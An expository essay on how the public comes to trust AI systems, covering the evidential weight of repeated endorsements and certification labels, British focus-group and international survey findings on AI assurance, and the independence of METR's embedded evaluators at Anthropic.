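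Even a full and accurate report on an AI system can mislead, because people judge by different standards. A manager might approve a program because it cuts costs, and a doctor might wrongly take the approval as a sign that the program is accurate. Certifiers' standards differ too. Schlicker and colleagues note that a certifier in the European Union might reject a system that one in the United States would accept.

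### Five endorsements of one test

Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the program meets her standard. The developer's test passes 90 per cent of programs that meet the standard and 30 per cent of those that don't. A program that meets it is therefore three times as likely to pass, so a pass raises her odds from even to 3 to 1, or a 75 per cent chance.

She then comes across five endorsements: the developer's report, a label from a certifier who read the report, a brochure that mentions the label, a manager who read the brochure, and a colleague who heard about it from the manager. If each endorsement came from a separate test, she could triple her odds five times, to 243 to 1. But all five repeat the result of the same test, so her odds are still 3 to 1.

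| What lies behind the five endorsements | Odds that the program is good | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent tests | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |
| Two independent tests, because the certifier ran one as well | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| One test, and a certifier who rejects half of the bad programs that pass it and none of the good ones | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| One test | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One faulty test, which good and bad programs pass equally often | 1 to 1 | 50% |

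In the last row, the developer might have tested the program on scans it had already learned from. The result would then not tell the doctor how well the program works on new scans, even if everyone who repeated it was sincere.

An endorsement adds evidence only if the endorser might have rejected a bad program. The certifier in the third row runs no new test, but her endorsement adds some evidence because she reads the report critically. The vendor would have printed the brochure even if the program were bad, so it adds no evidence. To tell these cases apart, the doctor would have to ask each endorser what they had looked at.

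### What people look for

People seldom ask that question. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) describes research for a British government unit that promotes *AI assurance*, which means checking AI systems and telling people the results. The company recruited 35 people of varied ages, ethnic groups, social classes and confidence with technology. Each attended two 90-minute online focus groups a week apart, with six groups in each round. The first round was about AI and what makes people trust other products. The second covered four uses of AI: unlocking a phone by face recognition, personalised healthcare, lesson planning and self-driving cars.

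Participants mostly assumed that somebody had tested the products they used, and had little interest in the details. They relied on a familiar brand, a friend's recommendation, a well-made website, a company's presence in the UK or the EU, or a certification mark. They liked the idea of certifying AI, and compared it with the British Lion mark on eggs. They cared more about who issued a certificate than how it was issued. They wanted an independent body with technical expertise, and did not trust developers to check products they profit from.

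How much a certificate reassured people depended on the risk. They didn't need one for face recognition on a phone, and many said one would not be enough for self-driving cars. They wanted to see other people use the cars first, although a few safe trips by neighbours are much weaker evidence of safety than a large test.

Most participants were also unaware that AI can be biased. The exceptions were some people from ethnic minorities and some who knew more about the technology. Participants found safety testing reassuring but the term "bias audit" unclear. A label that covered only safety might therefore satisfy most buyers while omitting bias, which matters most to the people the system treats worst.

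Shortcuts like these work only if people know what a symbol certifies. The padlock beside a web address shows only that the connection is encrypted, and a fraudulent shop can have one. Participants thought it meant that someone had checked and approved the site.

With only 35 participants, the study can't show how common these views are. Some participants asked for more detail about the checks, but only after the researchers had discussed the terms with them at length. The researchers asked what people found reassuring, so the results don't show whether the reassurance would be justified.

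### The farmers and the research team

The farmers in the crop-yield project at least knew whom they were trusting. Zhu and colleagues combined satellite data with records from individual farms to predict yields, including in regions that had supplied no data. Some farmers contributed data and others used the predictions. The team let others inspect its code, data and models as far as confidentiality allowed, but the farmers could not evaluate them. They relied on their trust in the team, as they did for the privacy guarantees.

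The farmers, however, had very little trust in third parties who might use the data, even for purposes that were supposed to benefit people. The encryption would have been the same whoever ran the project, so the difference in trust came from the farmers' opinion of the people involved.

A farmer can compare a predicted yield with her harvest and revise her opinion of the predictions, but she may never find out about a breach of privacy. Although her data never left the local server, the models trained on it did, and a trained model can reveal something about its data. The team encrypted the models, and she had to assume it had done so properly.

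People can also trust a team on matters it has not dealt with. If a farmer withdrew, the team would delete her data but would not immediately update the model trained on it. The team had considered how someone might misuse the data, but not the predictions. Zhu and colleagues wrote about their own project afterwards and report no measurements of the farmers' trust, so the case illustrates trust in a team but does not show how strong or accurate that trust was.

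### Does the system itself matter?

Zhu and colleagues also claim that, in general, the characteristics of an AI system play only a minor role in people's trust in it. They cite University of Queensland and KPMG's *Trust In Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a survey of more than 2,500 people that the university describes as nationally representative of Australia. The best predictor of trust was belief that current laws and safeguards are sufficient, with a coefficient of 0.50. The coefficients were −0.20 for uncertainty about AI's effects on society, 0.17 for belief that AI will create jobs, and 0.13 for familiarity with AI.

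The survey can't support the claim, because it did not measure how well any system worked. Respondents read a short description, then answered questions about AI in general or about one of four uses, such as diagnosing disease. The closest the analysis came to including a system characteristic was whether the questions concerned AI in general or a specific use. That variable had a coefficient of 0.03, but we can't tell from that what would happen if people learned that one diagnostic system makes ten times as many errors as another. When asked directly, 91 per cent of respondents said that technical robustness and safety were highly important for their trust.

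Experiments that do vary a system's performance can find large effects when people see that performance, as Jones and colleagues did with students who received feedback. The claim may still hold when people don't know how well a system works, as is true of most people with most systems.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, repeated the analysis with more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Institutional factors were again the strongest predictor of trust, with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for AI literacy and −0.08 for perceived risks. This survey did not measure the systems' performance either.

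The figure of 0.62 probably overstates the influence of institutions. The measure behind it combines the belief that laws are sufficient with confidence in companies, governments and other bodies "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public", which is close to asking whether people trust AI. Everyone also answered all the questions at the same time, so the influence could run the other way. Someone who already likes AI may conclude that the laws are adequate.

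People often trust the laws on AI without knowing of any. In the same survey, 43 per cent of respondents thought that current laws were sufficient to make AI safe, but 83 per cent weren't aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. At least 26 per cent must therefore have thought the laws sufficient without knowing of any, even if all of the other 17 per cent thought so too. The laws may be sufficient, but these respondents' opinion is poor evidence that they are.

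Gillespie and colleagues also asked which of eight safeguards would make people more willing to trust an AI system. Assurance by an independent third party ranked last, at 74 per cent, while the right to keep one's data out of the system ranked first, at 86 per cent. This seems to contradict the British focus groups, where independence mattered a lot. The wording may explain the difference, since the British participants couldn't tell whether "trusted third party" meant an independent body or a business.

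### The case for trusting institutions

The public may have no realistic alternative to this kind of trust. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, point out that most people don't choose the AI systems that affect them, and often don't know they have encountered one. Even someone who could assess one system could not assess them all. Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can only trust AI as an institution, meaning the rules that companies work under and the means of enforcing them.

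According to an account based on the work of the sociologist Anthony Giddens, people recognise an institution by its symbols, as they recognise a doctor by a white coat. They learn its norms by seeing what happens to members who break them, and they need to see that someone has the power to enforce them. For AI, this would require agreed signs of a trustworthy system, public penalties for bad ones, and expert auditors with the authority to act on what they find. Companies would write detailed documentation for the auditors, because ordinary people couldn't interpret it.

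Knowles and Richards think that explaining to the public how a system works could reduce trust, because it implies that people have to check the system themselves. People use computers without worrying about the chips inside. In Knowles and Richards' view, people should still be able to challenge a system in court, and past rulings would gradually establish what counts as trustworthy. This approach fits the English jurors' view of AI in medicine better than their view of AI in recruitment, since a rejected applicant can hardly challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

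This argument is theoretical, and it only partly solves the original problem, because people can't inspect the auditors either. They have to infer from ambiguous outward signs whether the auditors do their job. If a regulator penalises nobody for a year, that could mean every system is good or that nobody is checking. Institutional trust also doesn't help people tell approved systems apart. Someone who trusts them all equally will overestimate the worst and underestimate the best.

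### What a label covers

A label is only as reliable as the test behind it and the tester's independence. Suppose 100 good systems and 100 bad ones apply to each of two certifiers. One is careful, and the other is lenient because it depends on applicants' fees and doesn't want to lose customers.

| | Careful certifier | Lenient certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Good systems approved | 90 | 95 |
| Bad systems approved | 10 | 60 |
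| Share of approved systems that are good | 90% | 61% |

A buyer who can't tell the certifiers apart will trust both labels equally. Makers of bad systems have a strong incentive to find the lenient certifier and apply to it. If it receives applications for 200 bad systems for every 100 good ones, and approves 120 of the bad and 95 of the good, the share of its approved systems that are good falls to 44 per cent.

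Knowles and Richards accept that certification helps only if it is based on genuine audits, and they warn that having more and more companies certify themselves would damage trust.

A label can be true but incomplete. For example, a label for the melanoma classifier could give its overall accuracy but omit its weaker results on dark skin. Knowles and Richards add that a component may work perfectly inside an untrustworthy system. The British participants also wondered whether certification standards could keep up with AI.

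Some certificates cover an organisation instead of a product. Zhu and colleagues suggest certifying how maturely a company manages the ethics of its AI projects. The focus groups liked this type of certificate least because they assumed that a "certified AI company" would check its own products. They had misunderstood what an outside body would certify, but they had reason to be wary, since a company with excellent procedures can still produce a bad system.

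### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some AI companies have promised to let outsiders evaluate their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) mentions such a pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed. It also announces that the company has begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions, which give the public a secondary cue in place of evidence it couldn't have had.

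METR gets more primary cues than before, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, still relied partly on material that Anthropic had written: five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Evaluators inside the company, by contrast, can look for evidence themselves. METR tried to indicate where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence, so that readers could tell which ones they had to take on trust.

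According to Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), which quotes Anthropic's announcement, six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified, which is valuable because readers can then learn of an objection even though they can't see what was removed.

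Critics doubt that such evaluators are independent enough. In September, before Anthropic had published the terms, SE Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges thinks a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners in large banks, but a bank can't remove those examiners.

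Social ties affect how much weight a reader should give METR's findings, but they don't show that the findings are wrong. If evaluators might be reluctant to criticise their friends, a favourable report from them is weaker evidence than one from a stranger would be, and a critical report is stronger evidence.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators, and no standard for what they should see or how they should report it. The company says that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in people's confidence in the technology.

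Access doesn't guarantee a good evaluation either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter too. If a test is repeatable, a second evaluator can check for mistakes that the first evaluator's conclusion wouldn't reveal.

Few people will read the evaluators' reports. Most are more likely to hear that a model has had an "independent evaluation", and the British focus groups suggest that many will take this to mean that somebody has approved it. But a company could truthfully use that phrase even if the evaluators' report was damning.
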